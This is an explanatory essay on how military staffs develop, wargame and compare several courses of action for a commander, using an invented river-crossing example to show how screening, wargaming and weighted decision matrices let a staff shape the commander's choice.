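# How military staffs present several courses of action and recommend one

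## Courses of action, commanders and staffs

A course of action (COA) is one possible way to accomplish a military mission, described in enough detail to compare it with others. In the armed forces of the United States and most of its allies, officers who plan an operation usually write two or three COAs, test each against the enemy's likely reactions, compare the results, and recommend one to the commander. The US Army calls this routine the military decision-making process (MDMP). Defence ministers and presidents receive options in much the same format when they consider whether and how to use force.

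The commander has the authority to choose a course of action and order its execution. In this report, the term covers a president choosing among military options as well as a colonel leading a brigade. The staff consists of the officers or officials who gather information, draft the options and advise the commander, but have no authority to decide. Under the War Department's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1932), the commander alone answers to his superior for everything the unit does or fails to do, and a staff officer, as such, has no authority to command. Staff officers may issue orders in the commander's name, but the commander remains responsible for those orders, even if he has never seen them.

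The War Department explained that a growing force eventually produces more detail than one person can handle, and the commander then needs assistants. It sorted their work into personnel, intelligence, operations and supply, and these groupings survive in the section numbers G-1 to G-4. Modern staffs are large. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a US Army paper on planning in large-scale combat, Major John Harrell (2026) counts nine authorised posts in a division's long-range planning cell and five more in the cell that plans the next fight, and notes that some divisions have authority for more than 580 personnel. No general can read everything that so many people write, which is why much of it reaches the commander already sorted into options.

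### A river crossing and five tests

Suppose that at noon on Monday a division receives orders to cross a river and hold a bridgehead on the far bank by dawn on Thursday, so that a second division can pass through it. This is an ordinary task. Harrell recounts, for example, how the 9th Infantry Division attacked across the Douve River and seized bridgeheads there six days after landing in Normandy in June 1944.

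The invented division has two floating bridges, and its staff draws up three courses of action. *North* is a night assault beside the highway, along the shortest route and into the strongest defences. The division would cross with hours to spare, but many soldiers would die. *South* is a crossing at a bend twelve miles downstream, where there are few defenders but the roads are so poor that the division would only just make the deadline. *Air* is a helicopter landing behind the river to seize the one standing road bridge before the enemy can blow it up. This is the quickest option if it works, but failure would strand a battalion.

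Before the staff analyses an option in any depth, the option must pass five screening criteria, which are pass-or-fail tests:

- Suitable: the option accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's intent. Shelling the far bank from the near one may kill defenders, but it puts nobody across.
- Feasible: the division has the time, space and resources to do it. A plan that needs three floating bridges fails, because there are two.
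- Acceptable: the gain justifies the cost and the risk. A daylight assault fails if the infantry who survive it would be too few to hold the bridgehead.
- Distinguishable: the option differs significantly from the others. *North* moved three hundred yards upstream, with the same units in the same order, is still *North*.
- Complete: the option covers the operation from start to finish. A plan that stops when the first boats land, with no provision for getting tanks and fuel over, is unfinished.

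These tests leave different amounts of room for judgement. Feasibility is mostly a matter of counting bridges and hours. Acceptability depends on how many casualties a bridgehead is worth, which one would expect the commander to decide. Yet the staff applies the test first, and the commander may never see an option that the staff dropped because it would cause too many casualties. An option can also pass all five tests without anyone thinking it is good. A throwaway option, which the staff includes to fill out the set and does not expect anyone to choose, can be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete.

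### The seven steps

The Army sets out the MDMP in a field manual, FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, whose current edition is from November 2024. The seven steps have changed little in outline since the 1990s. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, also describes the first two steps in detail.

The process begins with *receipt of mission*, when the staff receives or expects an order from the higher headquarters. The staff collects maps, the higher headquarters' plans and its own running estimates, which are each section's continually updated picture of its field. The chief of staff drafts a planning timetable. The commander gives initial guidance on how to divide the time and which steps to shorten, and the headquarters sends out a first warning order so that subordinate units can start to prepare. By the Army's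 rule of thumb, a headquarters keeps a third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below it. The river division has 66 hours, so its staff should finish by about ten o'clock on Tuesday morning.

In *mission analysis*, the staff uses the higher headquarters' order and intelligence about the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians in the area to define the problem it must solve. The Center for Army Lessons Learned breaks this step into eighteen tasks. They produce a proposed problem statement, a proposed mission statement, lists of facts, assumptions and constraints, and a briefing to the commander. The commander then issues an intent (the purpose of the operation, its key tasks and the end state it should reach) and planning guidance. If the staff records as a fact that the road bridge is wired for demolition, it may never sketch *Air*.

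In the seventeenth of the eighteen tasks, the staff develops the evaluation criteria, the standards such as speed or risk that it will later use to compare options. No options exist yet. The general problem-solving method in the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2015) also puts criteria before possible solutions. This order gives some protection against a staff fitting its standards to a plan it already likes, but experienced officers can often guess which plans a given standard will favour.

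In *COA development*, the staff uses the mission statement, intent and guidance to produce the options, each with a sketch and a written account of which unit does what, when and why. Those that pass the screening make up the option set, the courses of action that the commander will see. For the river, these are *North*, *South* and *Air*.

*COA analysis* is mainly a staff wargame. Officers play each option move by move against the reactions they expect from the enemy. This corrects the outline options and adds timings, known weaknesses and a list of decisions that the commander will face during the fight. The analysis depends on finished products from the previous step, and Harrell criticises divisions that try to do both steps in a single meeting. More seriously, he reports that in most Warfighter Exercises, the large simulated battles in which the Army trains its senior headquarters, observers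 see divisions skip COA analysis and publish a conceptual plan. He worries that units then fight without the detail they need to coordinate with one another. Without the analysis, any options the staff compares are also untested.

In *COA comparison*, the staff uses the wargame results to assess each option against the evaluation criteria, often in a decision matrix (a table of scores and weights), and chooses one to recommend. At *COA approval*, the staff briefs the options and the recommendation, and the commander decides whether to accept the recommended option, choose another, alter or combine options, or reject them all and send the staff back to work. In the last step, *orders production*, the staff turns the approved course of action into a written order. The brigades that receive this order then begin their own receipt of mission.

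The process is more hurried than this outline suggests. Harrell writes that once fighting has begun, small teams repeat the steps for successive phases of the operation, and that a properly manned planning cell needs about two days for the full sequence. The river division has less than half that time.

Other forces use similar processes. The U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy describes the version used by American joint headquarters, which command more than one service, in nearly the Army's terms: develop, analyse and compare alternatives, then select the best. The Marine Corps process has six steps, one fewer than the Army's. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* gives the aim of COA development as "one or more options", so a single course of action is allowed. Allied headquarters plan under NATO's *AJP-5*, which Britain also publishes, while British Army units in the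 field commonly use the combat estimate, a shorter list of seven questions.

### From the commander's estimate to FM 5-0

The format descends from the "estimate of the situation", a set order of reasoning for a commander making a decision. It usually starts with the mission, considers the strengths and possible actions of both sides, compares the commander's own possible actions, and ends with a decision. The US Naval War College issued a text of that name in successive revisions from 1910 and kept its essentials in *Sound Military Decision* (1936). For the Army, the War Department's 1932 manual included a form for the estimate alongside model orders for attacks, retirements and river crossings. Its opening chapter replaced one from 1928. The War Department offered the manual as a guide and warned officers against following it rigidly and blindly.

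In the 1932 list of general staff functions, the staff gathers information for the commander, works out the details of "his plan", and translates his decision into orders. This wording treats the plan as the commander's, although the War Department allowed subordinates to originate plans if the commander authorised them. The list does not include drafting alternatives and arguing for one. By 1997, the Department of the Army's *FM 101-5*, a late edition in the series that had taken over this material in 1940, gave "making recommendations" its own heading among the duties common to all staff officers. Over the century, the estimate changed from a discipline for one person's thinking into a procedure for many people, who took over much of that thinking.

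Later changes were mostly to which manual contained the MDMP. FM 5-0 replaced FM 101-5 in 2005. The Army expanded it in 2010 to cover preparation, execution and assessment as well as planning, then withdrew it in 2012. The MDMP was then in FM 6-0 until the Army brought back FM 5-0 as a manual devoted to planning, as Stenson (2022) reported in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

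### Why the staff offers more than one

The Army's own case for several options is fairly brief. An extract from its doctrine published by The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military handbooks, describes the MDMP as an aid to critical and creative thinking, through which leaders compare alternatives and select the best. A staff can't call a plan the best without comparing it to another. Developing several options also guards against settling on the first workable idea, which a tired staff will otherwise refine until it seems like the only choice. Planners also say that work on a rejected option is not wasted. If the enemy shifts his reserves to the highway on Wednesday, a division that has already wargamed *South* can switch to that plan.

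The drawback of the full process is the time it takes. It suits a headquarters with enough time and people to examine multiple courses of action thoroughly, and every hour it uses is an hour its subordinates lose. Harrell thinks it unrealistic to complete the whole sequence every day, especially with more than one option. Commanders in a hurry therefore limit the number of options, sometimes to one they dictate themselves.

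Presenting several plans also helps preserve the commander's authority to decide. A commander who receives one finished plan can only approve or reject it, and with dawn on Thursday approaching, rejecting it is hardly possible. Three plans give the commander a choice, but the staff has already shaped that choice by the time the river division's general sits down to the briefing. It has proposed the wording of the mission and the standards of comparison, picked three ideas out of perhaps a dozen to sketch, scored those three, and marked one as its favourite.

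The general provided the intent and the guidance, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned expects commanders to carry out their own mission analysis alongside the staff's so that they can check the staff's work. A commander who has done that and knows rivers may see at once that a fourth option is missing, but one who has spent the night on the telephone to corps headquarters may miss it. In both cases the order is issued in the general's name, and the general alone is responsible for the result.

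Formal authority determines who is responsible for the choice, but not who shaped it. To find out who did, one could hold the river, the enemy and the two bridges fixed and change only the staff's work: put a different third option beside *North* and *South*, give more weight to speed, or recommend a different plan. The staff's steering power is how far the general's choice shifts under such changes. If the choice hardly shifts, the staff has only saved the general some work. If it shifts a good deal, what does the commander still decide when the staff drafts the options, scores them and recommends one?

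## How staffs develop and test options

After mission analysis, the commander gives the staff planning guidance, broad or detailed, on the kind of plan to look for. The Center for Army Lessons Learned wants commanders to name the courses of action that the staff should examine and rule out any they would refuse. Suppose the general of the river division says only that the bridgehead matters more than casualties, up to a point. The planners then have to decide where that point is, perhaps without discussing it, and the general will see their answer only in the options they bring back.

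### Building a course of action

Planners begin by assessing relative combat power. They count the fighting units on each side two levels down (battalions, for a division), calculate the ratio, and adjust it for morale, training and other intangible factors. They then compare the result with a historical minimum ratio for the planned type of operation. For an attack on a prepared position, the customary minimum is three to one.

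Suppose three enemy battalions hold the highway crossing and the division can bring eight against them in one night. That is about 2.7 to one, so *North* fails the three-to-one test. But if the intelligence officer believes that one of the three has lost half its soldiers, the ratio becomes eight to two and a half, or 3.2 to one, and *North* passes. The general will then see *North* on a briefing slide, but probably won't see that it passed because of a guess about one battalion.

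Next the staff generates options. The Center for Army Lessons Learned prefers brainstorming, which takes time but gives the widest range of choices. The planners start from the decisive operation, the action that directly accomplishes the mission, which the commander's guidance should already have identified. They then add shaping operations, which create the conditions for success, and sustaining operations, which keep the force supplied and able to fight. If they all picture the decisive operation the same way, they tend to produce variations on a single idea. Other ideas get dropped before anyone writes them down. For example, a captain who suggests asking corps for a later deadline may be told that this is not the mission, and the general will never learn of the suggestion.

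The staff then arrays forces, or works out how many units each task needs. At this stage the staff counts generic battalions without specifying which ones. If an option needs more units than the division has, and better training or morale can't make up the difference, the staff must decide whether the option is still feasible. A planner can often make an option feasible by shrinking its reserve, or infeasible by insisting on a larger one. The general will see the size of the reserve in the finished plan, but not that one more battalion in reserve would have made *South* infeasible.

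The planners use the array to write a broad concept, a short account of how these forces will accomplish the mission. The staff also drafts the concept's statement of where the commander will accept risk, although the commander is responsible for that risk. In *South*, for example, the planners might leave only a thin screen opposite the highway. The general can object to that, but he will not see the other places where they considered taking the risk. The planners also group the units under headquarters, normally giving each headquarters two to five manoeuvre units in a fast-moving attack.

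The operations officer then turns each concept into a brief written statement and a sketch. The sketch shows boundaries, routes, objectives and the main effort (the subordinate unit whose task matters most at that moment). The officer has to choose what to emphasize when drawing it. For example, the poor roads to the downstream bend may look much like the highway on a sketch.

Finally, the staff applies the five screening criteria, changing, adding or dropping options, and briefs the remaining ones to the commander. This briefing comes before the wargame and lets the commander check the staff's work. He hears the reasoning behind each option, along with at least two enemy courses of action, the most likely and the most dangerous. He can change the options, pick which ones go forward, or reject them all and make the staff start again. But if the staff dropped an option without telling him,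 he can restore it only if he thinks of it himself.

### Why three, and when only one

The Center for Army Lessons Learned asks for "several" courses of action without specifying a number. The habit of writing three appears to come largely from teaching. *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (Thunholm, 2000), a paper on tactical decision-making, describes how Swedish officers were trained to write at least two enemy courses of action and three of their own, each running to the end of the battle. The Swedish regulation gave little detail about the process, and instructors passed on the details mainly by word of mouth.

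Staffs also have practical reasons for usually preparing three options. With two, a commander who dislikes one is back to approving or refusing the other. Testing more than three soon takes a lot of time. Three options against two enemy courses of action make six pairings to wargame, and a fourth option adds two more. The river division's staff has 22 hours for everything. Three is a sensible compromise between variety and time, but it isn't necessarily the best number for every problem.

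A commander can also order the staff to develop only one option, called a directed course of action (directed COA). This saves time and takes the choice of the main idea away from the staff. If the general orders *North*, nobody can hide it among weaker ideas or drop it during brainstorming. But the staff still estimates the enemy's strength, sizes the reserve, draws the sketch and decides what counts as a serious flaw, so a staff that thinks *North* is a mistake can use any of these tasks to argue against it. The general also loses the chance to learn that *South* was better, because the staff doesn't develop it.

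### The staff wargame

Before the war game starts, the staff gathers maps and estimates, lists the friendly forces, reviews its assumptions and picks out the critical events, such as the first boats landing or the enemy committing its reserve. The staff uses the same list of forces for every option so that a plan it favours isn't tested with extra troops.

The staff also decides how to divide the battle. In the belt method, it plays events across the whole front, one strip of ground at a time. In the avenue-in-depth method, it follows a single line of advance from beginning to end. The box method isolates one critical area. The Center for Army Lessons Learned suggests it for river crossings and for staffs short of time, so the river division would probably use it. But the staff has to assume that units outside the box can handle most of what happens to them. If the planners draw the box for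 *Air* tightly around the road bridge, for instance, they leave out the flight to it.

In the war game, the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and should try to win. The operations officer plays the friendly commander and normally chooses the technique for the game. A neutral controller, who in a brigade is the executive officer, runs the session. Other officers represent artillery, supply and protection, and the personnel officer estimates losses.

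Each turn has an action, a reaction and a counteraction. In *South*, the first infantry cross at the bend at ten on Wednesday night and the engineers start on the bridges. The intelligence officer sends the enemy reserve down from the highway, and the operations officer responds with artillery on the road. If the reserve's drive takes four hours, the first tanks may be across in time to meet it, but if it takes two, the reserve reaches the bank while the infantry are alone. Nobody can look up the right figure, so the staff continue the game with an estimate that one of them proposes.

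The staff usually records the results of the war game in a synchronization matrix, a table that shows what each part of the force should be doing at each stage of the battle and how the enemy may respond. It can also use numbered notes keyed to a map. Either way, the record covers the assets and time each task needs, the strengths and weaknesses found, and the decisions the commander will face. The commander may attend the game and change an option during play. A briefing on the results is optional.

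The players are supposed to avoid defending an option just because they wrote it, and to save comparisons between options for the next step. These rules are sensible but hard to enforce. The intelligence officer has spent the past day working with the people whose plan he is trying to defeat, and the general cannot tell from the matrix how hard he tried to defeat it.

### Deciding without comparing

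All this work assumes that people make better plans by developing several and choosing between them. Gary Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, proposed a different account of how experienced people decide. In his recognition-primed decision model, they recognise a situation as typical, recall the action that usually fits it, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it would, they stop looking for other options.

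The idea grew out of research that Klein, an American psychologist, and two colleagues did in the 1980s on officers in charge at fires. Such an officer doesn't normally list three ways to fight a house fire and score them. Klein and other colleagues later studied chess players and found that the first move a skilled player thought of was usually a good one. However, a general can't see the whole battlefield the way a chess player sees the whole board.

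Experienced commanders seem to do much the same. In a summary of research on tactical planning, Thunholm wrote that they decide by recognition and mental simulation, contrary to official models. The National Research Council, in *Planning* (1998), also found that observed planning "differs significantly from that prescribed by doctrine".

People may be wrong to skip the comparison. In 2003 the US Army's battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried a planning method built on Klein's ideas, in which the commander picks a concept early and the staff tests and details it. Serving and retired officers formed a brigade staff and planned a series of offensive operations and a stability mission. They estimated that the method took at least 30 per cent less time than the MDMP, but some felt they had rushed mission analysis. Their own estimate of the time saved is little evidence of whether the plans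 were any better.

### Testing the procedures

*The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support Upon Selecting a Tactical Course of Action* (Fallesen, Carter and colleagues, 1992) reports a US Army experiment on how officers make the final choice. Fourteen two-person teams of officers, similar in rank to those on division staffs, each had to choose between two courses of action for a division attack and justify their choice. Some teams could work as they liked, some followed nine written steps, and some followed similar steps with computer support. The researchers compared the teams' answers with a solution that an expert panel had prepared over several months.

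The teams that followed a procedure wrote significantly better justifications. The teams without one left out steps, repeated others and were less objective. Computer support prevented arithmetic errors but did not improve the justifications further. This is some evidence for a structured method, but a better justification doesn't necessarily mean a better plan. All the teams were also comparing two options that someone else had written, so the experiment can't show whether developing the second one was worthwhile.

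Thirteen of the 14 teams reached a conclusion before the procedure called for one. They also seemed to adjust their more subjective scores to fit the option they had already chosen. Still, five teams eventually switched to the other option, which suggests the comparison was not just for show. Fallesen and colleagues thought the teams compared the options more effectively when they looked for reasons one might fail than when they added up scores.

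Peter Thunholm, a Swedish lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in psychology, tested whether staffs should develop several options at all. He thought the Swedish process spent too much time on writing alternatives and too little on understanding the situation. He also doubted that three detailed plans could capture a battle in which each side's moves depend on the other's. He designed a replacement called Planning Under Time pressure. The planner works out what the mission requires, sketches possible concepts, develops one into a credible plan, wargames it, fixes its faults and prepares for contingencies. The full version allows alternatives only as sketches, and a quicker version leaves them out.

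*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports two experiments comparing this method with the traditional Swedish one. Officers using the new method decided significantly faster and were more confident in their decisions. On average, their plans were as good as those made with the traditional method in the first experiment and better in the second. In Thunholm's research with Swedish Army groups planning at division level, the single-option method was about 20 per cent faster and produced somewhat bolder plans. About 90 per cent of participants committed to a course of action before the official decision point, nearly the same share as in the American experiment.

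These experiments are the most direct evidence on the question, and they count against writing three full plans when time is short. However, Thunholm was testing a method he had invented, and his 2006 summary omits the number of participants and the details of the task. The quality of a plan is also hard to measure, because it depends partly on how the enemy responds. Thunholm himself had written that there was no agreement on what makes a military decision good, and the first of the six criteria he proposed was the time it takes, which favors a faster method by definition.

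A Canadian trial of a more intuitive planning process had a similar result. The new process did better than the standard one on efficiency and the quality of planning products, but participants trusted it less and thought it more likely to lead to errors, including critical ones.

Sweden adopted Thunholm's method, and by 2006 it was the only tactical planning model that the National Defence College taught to army and navy officers. The Swedish Defence University reported in *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021) that it was used at platoon level in all three services. Wallin's *Rethinking military planning* also places its use mainly at the lower tactical levels. A platoon commander has almost no staff and has often practised the situation before, so recognition has a good chance of working. It is probably less suited to a president considering an invasion,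 who has a very large staff and may never have ordered an invasion before.

Klein and Thunholm's side answers that if a staff misunderstands an unfamiliar situation, it will write three bad options instead of one, and it could have used the time it spent on the second and third to find out what was going on. That is a fair point about the quality of the options, but it is less reassuring about who controls the decision. Thunholm describes his method as centred on the commander and the traditional one as centred on the staff, which is true only if the commander supplies the concept. If the staff supplies it, the commander has only one plan to approve.

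### What comparison is good for

There is also a reasonable case for the full process. Marr (2001) argued that the MDMP helps commanders counteract the biases common to all human judgement, and that analysis beforehand improves intuitive decisions once the fighting starts. On this view, the staff learns about the battle by working through several versions of it, even if it discards most of them.

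Comparison can also expose assumptions. *North* depends on one enemy battalion being at half strength, and *South* on the enemy's reserve being slow. A staff working only on *North* may stop noticing its assumption, because everything else in the plan relies on it. When the staff also considers *South*, somebody has to explain why the division should choose *North* and attack the stronger defences, and that explanation has to mention the half-strength battalion.

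Planners also treat rejected options as possible branch plans, which are variations ready for use if events go differently. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, from the Marine Corps Association, lists branches among the main results of the wargame, along with sequels, the operations that might follow. But a staff can also find branches by wargaming a single plan, as Thunholm's officers do. Rejected options add to those branches only if the staff developed them far enough to use.

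Rolls (2020), in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, wants the Canadian Army to adopt a recognitional planning method alongside its existing ones. He opens with an example from December 1944, when General Patton and his staff took an hour and a quarter to plan Third Army's turn north into the German salient in the Ardennes. This is a good example of speed, but the staff also prepared three lines of attack, each with its own code word, because Patton did not yet know what would come out of his meeting with Eisenhower that morning. Having several plans was useful to him, and they were quick to make.

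### How much work each option gets

The argument for comparison is weaker if staffs don't fully develop the options they compare. *Enemy Course of Action Prediction* (Rector, 1995), an American officer's study of Army planning, explains how this happens. Operations planners want to know what the enemy will do before they write a plan, but intelligence planners want to see the plan before they predict how the enemy will respond. They pass drafts back and forth until one friendly course of action fits one enemy course of action, which uses up much of the available time. Rector writes that this usually produces one fully developed friendly option, and that any others are "frequently just skeletal in substance".

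Fallesen's *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* lists failure to generate alternatives, missing evaluations and inadequate wargaming among the faults researchers found. The Center for Army Lessons Learned calls it a "common pitfall" to develop one good option alongside several throwaways. Harrell also describes divisions skipping course-of-action analysis in large exercises.

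The best estimate is that staffs work seriously on only one option in a typical set, but the evidence is fairly weak. Although Rector interviewed 32 division and corps planners, his remark about skeletal options is his own judgement, not a count of their answers. The other reports describe faults without measuring how much time staffs spend on each option, and most are based on exercises or laboratory studies. A headquarters with weeks to plan may do better.

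If the estimate is right, the river division's general has less choice on Tuesday morning than the three slides suggest. He may prefer *South* to *North*, but the staff has spent the night working on *North*, and the brigades need their orders in an hour.

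## Weighted decision matrices and how they can be tuned

The river division's staff now has to explain to the general why it prefers *North*. Many staffs do this with a decision matrix, a table that lists the criteria down the side and the options across the top. The staff scores each option on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results:

T(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

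T(a) is the total for option a, s₁(a) is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and n is the number of criteria. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is much harder to check whether the staff chose sensible criteria, weights and scores. Small changes in any of these can change which option wins.

### Ranks, measurements and weights

The scores can be ranks or measurements. With ranks, the best option on a criterion gets 1, the next best gets 2, and the lowest total wins. Marine Corps University's *Rank Comparison*, a page from an online course, teaches this method and claims that it minimises "perceptual bias and intuitive insight". That seems too generous, because an officer who scores two plans 1 and 2 for simplicity is still using intuition to judge which is simpler.

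Ranks also hide how much the plans differ. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) compares an artillery plan that would keep enemy air defences quiet for sixty minutes with a deception plan that would do so for thirty. The artillery plan ranks first and the deception plan second, but the ranks would be the same if the figures were sixty and fifty-nine. Brender, a retired major who has taught the MDMP, therefore suggests that planners may want to show the numbers. Measured scores, for which the highest total usually wins, keep this information. But the staff has to put minutes, casualties and truckloads of fuel on a common scale before adding them, so somebody has to decide how many minutes are worth one casualty.

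The staff drafts the criteria and the commander approves them, according to an Army captain's short guide to the matrix in the *Army Chemical Review* (Schropfer, 2016). This now happens during mission analysis, but *Tactical Decision Making* (Davis, 1993), an infantry major's thesis, describes an earlier Army process in which the staff chose and weighted its criteria only after the wargame.

Planners have more freedom with the weights, although Brender requires them to weight risks to the mission, such as being late, above risks to the force, such as casualties. The size of the difference is "completely at the planner's discretion". In the river example, Brender's rule would make punctuality outweigh casualties before the general had expressed any view.

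### A third option that reverses the result

Suppose corps headquarters takes back the helicopters. The staff drops *Air* and compares *North* with *South* on five equally weighted criteria. *North* is faster, simpler and easier to supply, while *South* results in fewer casualties and has a better chance of surprising the enemy. With three first places and two seconds, *North* totals 7 against 8 for *South*, and wins because the lower total is better.

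If the staff doubles the weights on casualties and surprise, the totals become 11 for *North* and 10 for *South*, and *South* wins. Changing the weights is acceptable in itself, since officers can reasonably disagree about how much casualties should count. The general can settle the question if he knows that the result depends on it.

With the weights equal again, a planner adds *Ferry*, a crossing at an old ferry landing a mile past the bend, because the staff still wants three options on its slides. The approach is slower and more complicated than the one to the bend, supplies are harder to bring up, and there are a few more defenders and more enemy lookouts. *Ferry* is therefore worse than *South* on all five criteria, though it would still lose fewer lives than attacking the highway defences and surprise the enemy more. It will probably pass the test of being distinguishable if it uses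 different roads and a different brigade from *South*, although the general might object that it is the same option again.

| Criterion | *North* / *South*, equal weights | *North* / *South*, last two doubled | *North* / *South* / *Ferry*, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Simplicity | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Supply | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Casualties | 2 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 / 2 |
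| Surprise | 2 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 / 2 |
| **Total (lowest wins)** | **7 / 8** | **11 / 10** | **9 / 8 / 13** |

A throwaway option has reversed the result, and *South* now beats *North* by 8 to 9, although the staff has learned nothing new about either.

*Ferry* ranks last on speed, simplicity and supply, so *North* still leads *South* by one place on each. On casualties and surprise, *Ferry* ranks between the two, which moves *North* from second to third and widens *South*'s lead on each from one place to two. This changes the overall gap between *North* and *South* exactly as much as doubling the weights on those two criteria did.

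Decision theorists call the principle that this breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It holds that the order of two options should depend only on how those two compare with each other, whatever else is on the list. Adding up ranks violates it because an option's rank depends on how many of the other options did better. (People choosing without a matrix can show a similar shift, known as the attraction effect, and software that adds up ranks has the same flaw as a staff that does so.)

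The general could protect himself by asking for a matrix that compares only *North* and *South*. This works here, but comparing options two at a time doesn't always produce a winner. With three serious options and three criteria, the first can beat the second, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first, each on two of the three criteria.

Measured scores avoid the problem only if the staff fixes the scale without reference to the options. Suppose the staff gives the best option on each of five criteria 100 points and the worst 0, then averages the scores. *North* leads on speed, simplicity and supply and averages 60, while *South* leads on the other two criteria and averages 40. Then the staff adds *Ferry*, which trails *South* on speed, simplicity and supply by as much as *South* trails *North*. *Ferry* scores 0 on those three criteria and *South* rises to 50 on each.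 This lifts *South*'s average to 70, above *North*'s, which is still 60. If the staff had fixed the scale for speed, for example from noon on Wednesday to dawn on Thursday, adding *Ferry* would not have changed the other two options' speed scores.

### Other ways to change the winner

A staff can get the same effect by splitting a criterion. If it replaces casualties with two criteria, killed and wounded, *North* and *South* tie at 9 on ranks. If it also splits surprise into surprise about the time and surprise about the place, the totals are 11 and 10 in favour of *South*, just as with the doubled weights. This can easily happen by accident. The engineers and the supply officers may each ask for a criterion that is mostly about roads, and nobody notices that roads now count twice.

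Choosing the criteria after the wargame makes the matrix even easier to tune, because the staff already knows which option does well on what. If it replaces just one criterion, supply, with the security of the flanks, on which *South* did better in the wargame, then *South* wins three criteria out of five. Davis argued that choosing the criteria matters even more than choosing the course of action, which should follow from them, and complained that too often the reverse happened. He also saw that late criteria could cause problems without any tuning, because the commander and the staff made their estimates in parallel and, without agreed criteria, might judge the same options by different standards.

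A staff can also tune a matrix by using ranks. Suppose *North* is ten minutes faster, slightly simpler and slightly easier to supply, but *South* would save two hundred soldiers. *South* would win on almost any scale that measured the size of these differences. On ranks, where the lower total wins, *North* wins 7 to 8, because ten minutes and two hundred soldiers each count for one place. A staff that prefers *North* can stick to ranks, as many staffs would have done anyway.

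The first of two weighting mistakes Schropfer describes is giving the larger weights to the less important criteria. Some officers do this when the lowest total wins, because multiplying an important criterion by two looks like a penalty on it. But a weight multiplies the gap between first and second place, so the most important criterion needs the largest weight. In Schropfer's example, option A ranks first on the more important of two criteria and option B ranks first on the other. Doubling the more important criterion gives A 4 and B 5, so A wins. Doubling the other gives A 5 and B 4, so the staff recommends the option that is worse on the more important criterion.

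This mistake is easy to make, and the U.S. Army appears to have made a similar one in its own doctrine. In April 2016 it issued replacement pages for *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the manual that then contained the MDMP, partly to correct "errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". Some staffs may have set their weights incorrectly because they followed the manual.

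The second mistake is overweighting, or giving one criterion so much weight that the others can't affect the result. Schropfer compares two options on four criteria with weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, where the lower total wins. A is better on the first criterion and B on the other three. Both total 18, and Schropfer expects the staff to break the tie in favour of A because it is better on the most important criterion. If the top weight is 5 instead, A totals 17 and B totals 16, so B wins. He concludes that the largest weight should be at least one less than the sum of the others.

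When a matrix compares two options using whole-number weights, a criterion whose weight equals or exceeds the sum of the others effectively makes the rest of the table irrelevant. With three criteria, doubling the weight of one is enough to do this, because 2 equals 1 plus 1. Brender recommends using two to four criteria, preferably three, and gives "twice or three times as important" as examples of weighting. Staffs that follow this advice while using ranks may often be deciding on one criterion without realising it. A general who cares about holding the bridgehead above everything else may want that criterion to decide the matter alone, but the staff should tell him that it does.

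### Error and intent

Each of these changes can happen without anyone trying to influence the general. The table alone can't show whether a captain doubled the wrong weight because he misunderstood the manual or a colonel doubled it to get his plan approved.

Documented cases of a staff deliberately adjusting its weights to get the answer it wanted are hard to find. A staff that did this would be unlikely to record it, so claims about how often it happens, including the claim that it never does, are mostly guesses. Davis comes closest to describing the motive. He writes that the staff uses the matrix and its criteria to justify its recommended option to the commander. A staff that sees the matrix this way has probably chosen an option before filling in the table. However, Davis doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, and when he tested his own proposed criteria, he assumed that the staff would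 be "sufficiently 'honest'" in the wargame.

The small experiment by Fallesen and colleagues is better evidence. Officers in it seemed to adjust their scores to fit an early choice. They had no career or plan of their own at stake, so they were more likely reading ambiguous facts in a way that supported what they already believed. A staff that has worked all night on one option has more reason to read the facts in its favor.

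If the staff has tilted the matrix towards *South*, the general is equally likely to choose *South* whether or not anyone meant him to. Intent matters more for the remedy. Training can correct weights that run in the wrong direction, but it won't stop officers who tilt the matrix deliberately. A better safeguard against them is to record the criteria and weights before the wargame and make the staff explain any later change. If three criteria change overnight and every change helps the same option, the chief of staff should at least ask why.

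### Testing how firm the result is

In a sensitivity analysis, the staff works out how much the weights or scores would have to change for another option to win. Army researchers and a contractor built this into a computer program in the 1970s. *A Prototype Aid for Evaluating Alternative Courses of Action for Tactical Engagement* (Kibler, Watson and colleagues, 1978) describes the program, which they wrote for division staffs to run on the IBM 5100, an early portable computer. The user scored each option on 24 factors, grouped under terrain, enemy forces, own forces, weather and risk, and the option with the highest weighted total won.

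The program used an unusual weighting method in which the user identified the best and worst options for each factor, then judged how much the difference between them mattered. The most important difference got a weight of 100, and the others got a percentage of that. Suppose *North* would result in 210 casualties and *South* in 200. Casualties matter greatly in general, but they would deserve a small weight here because the options differ by only ten. An officer who gave casualties a high weight on principle would let that small difference decide the comparison.

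This method can also deal with *Ferry*, if the staff applies it consistently. On the scale from 0 to 100, adding *Ferry* doubled the distance between the best and worst options on speed, simplicity and supply, so the staff should double the weights on those three. *North* then gets 75 and *South* 62.5, which restores the original order. But the staff has to reconsider its weights every time the set of options changes, and tired people can easily forget to do so.

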